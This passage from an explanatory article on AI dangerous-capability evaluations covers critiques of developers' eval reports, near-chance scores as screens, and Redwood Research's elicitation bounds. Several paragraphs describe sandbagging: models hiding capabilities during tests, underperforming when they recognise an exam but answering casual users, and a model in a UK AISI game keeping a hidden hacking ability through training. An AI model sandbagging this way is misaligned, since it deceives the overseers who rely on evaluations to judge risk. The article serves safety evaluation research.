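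Barrett and colleagues also questioned whether severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. In both cases, one bad change got past ordinary checks without anyone trying to hide it. The CrowdStrike case is a reasonable counterexample because estimated losses were at least $2 billion in Britain alone, but Knight Capital's losses were below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. A test of hazardous knowledge is open to the same objection if an attacker can cause the harm without the knowledge it covers.

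Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft, but the main text of the review contains no reply from it. Google had already listed several possible defeaters in its safety case and argued that the case would still hold in the near future. The reviewers wanted Google to estimate the remaining risks and explain why they were acceptable. They were unsure whether Google had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for deployment.

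Later results show why such a safety case should specify when it stops being valid. Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges, and Google DeepMind had not linked these tests to explicit criteria for acceptable risk. Barrett and colleagues recommend that a safety case state what observed behaviour would invalidate it, especially since developers are working to improve some of the abilities it assumes models lack.

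### Results that would change the conclusion

Stein-Perlman (2025) had made a similar criticism of reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on most of its biology tests, but the company did not explain why it thought the model fell short of dangerous capability. Google published results from six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing them with human scores or stating what result would change its conclusion. Anthropic gave thresholds for many tests but mostly did not explain what they meant or which tests its conclusion depended on.

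His examples also show how much low scores can depend on the evaluator's effort. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, one set of scores rose from 5 to 100 percent. Stein-Perlman agrees with Meta that the model wasn't dangerous, but he thinks Meta's tests hadn't shown this. On an AI research test, Google's score rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

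*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a list of details that such reports should include, and found more basic omissions. None of the three gave an example question from its tests. All three included results from some version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Readers need both human scores and confidence intervals to interpret a low score, but Google left out the human scores for these results, and OpenAI and Anthropic left out the confidence intervals.

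One commenter defended Anthropic's high thresholds by arguing that current tests poorly predict what models can do in practice. If that is right, low scores on the same tests are also poor evidence of safety.

Multiple-choice tests are easier to defend as early screens, which take few resources to run and help a developer decide where to focus. Google uses automated tests partly to decide whether a new model version needs more of the specialised evaluations that give early warning of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic once described LAB-Bench as a "rule-out evaluation", meaning that a low enough score would be evidence that a model lacks dangerous capabilities. When it assessed Claude Sonnet 3.7, it said that scores had become too high for this purpose.

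A screen still needs a stated cutoff, and its most serious error is to pass a model that has the dangerous capability. Suppose a developer screens 100 model versions, of which 20 are capable, with the probabilities from the earlier example. Eighty versions score near chance, including 4 of the capable ones. If a near-chance score exempts a version from all further testing, the developer avoids four-fifths of that testing but misses a fifth of the capable versions. With the extra checks, it would miss about 2 percent of them. If the screen only decides which versions to test first, capable versions that score near chance are still tested, but later.

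### What users can draw out and what a model may hide

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation as one that puts an upper limit on how dangerously a model could perform in use. An ordinary test score gives only a lower limit. A model that gets 40 percent of the questions right can do at least that well under the test conditions, but the evaluator needs further evidence to show that it can't do better. Redwood distinguishes two purposes for that evidence.

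Human-bounding elicitation estimates an upper limit on what people could get a model to do. A team of testers stands in for attackers and tries to draw out dangerous performance with prompts, tools and further training. An evaluator judges whether the limit is sound by comparing the team's skills, time and access with the attackers'. In Redwood's example, a team of 100 full-time contractors would probably be larger and more skilled than all the lone terrorists who might use the model.

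This comparison is difficult once anyone can download the weights, because no team can represent every researcher who might later improve the model. A developer that keeps the weights secure can repeat its tests as methods improve.

Generalization-bounding elicitation puts a bound on what the model might do because real use differs from the test. Something in an ordinary request could trigger dangerous behaviour that evaluators didn't see, without any user intending it. Comparing the testers with attackers doesn't rule out this risk, because the obstacle is the model's own behaviour. A developer could start with a "helpful-only" version, trained to comply with all requests. This should remove a general reluctance to discuss harmful subjects, since that reluctance would also appear during the training, but it may not remove sandbagging limited to a few important tests.

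Training on the dangerous task itself is a stronger method, but it can only correct underperformance that occurs during the training. In Redwood's example, a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. If the model sandbags on only one task, and that task is in the test set, the training may not correct the sandbagging. In the UK AI Security Institute's game, training Oak on other tasks similarly failed to reveal its hidden hacking ability. The method can also fail if human demonstrations teach an approach worse than the model's own.

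A model that sandbags on only a few tasks may show an odd pattern of strengths, and ordinary training is more likely to correct a model that sandbags on many. Redwood expects these effects to help developers least when they can't predict how well a model should do. That includes many new, hard tests on which a near-chance score would seem unremarkable.

Goemans and colleagues consider sandbagging less relevant to a safety case that deals only with misuse. They are right if the model hides its knowledge from everyone, including attackers. But a model could underperform when it recognises an exam, yet answer the same question from an ordinary user. Models told to behave this way did so in the experiment with exam-style and casual questions. A developer that relies on a near-chance score to rule out misuse therefore needs both kinds of evidence, even if it has no reason to think the model has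 harmful aims.

### Decisions that a near-chance score can support

How much extra evidence a developer needs depends on what it would do differently because of the score and how easily it could reverse that decision.

| Decision | Role of a near-chance score | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Which models to test in depth first | Enough alone | None, if every model still gets tested |
| Whether to skip costlier tests of a small model | Partial support | Letter and refusal counts, a second scoring rule, and training on worked answers from the same test |
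| Whether to offer a model online without biology filters | Partial support | The same checks, plus open-ended questions, tests with documents and search, and trials with users |
| Whether to publish a model's weights | Partial support | All of the above, plus tests of how cheaply further training adds the missing knowledge |
| Whether to remove a filter whose refusals caused the score | None | A test of the model without the filter |
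| Whether a larger successor needs testing | None | Tests of the successor |
| Whether a model would act safely if it had the capability | None | Evidence about its behaviour and aims |

A cautious developer can rely on a near-chance score alone only when a mistake would do little harm, such as when deciding which tests to run first. Using the score to skip a test is riskier, because the developer may never discover the mistake. Using it to justify offering the model online is riskier still, although the developer can monitor use, add a filter or withdraw the model. These remedies work poorly once the weights are published, because people can copy and share the weights. The developer therefore has to consider what users could do with the model several years later, using better methods.
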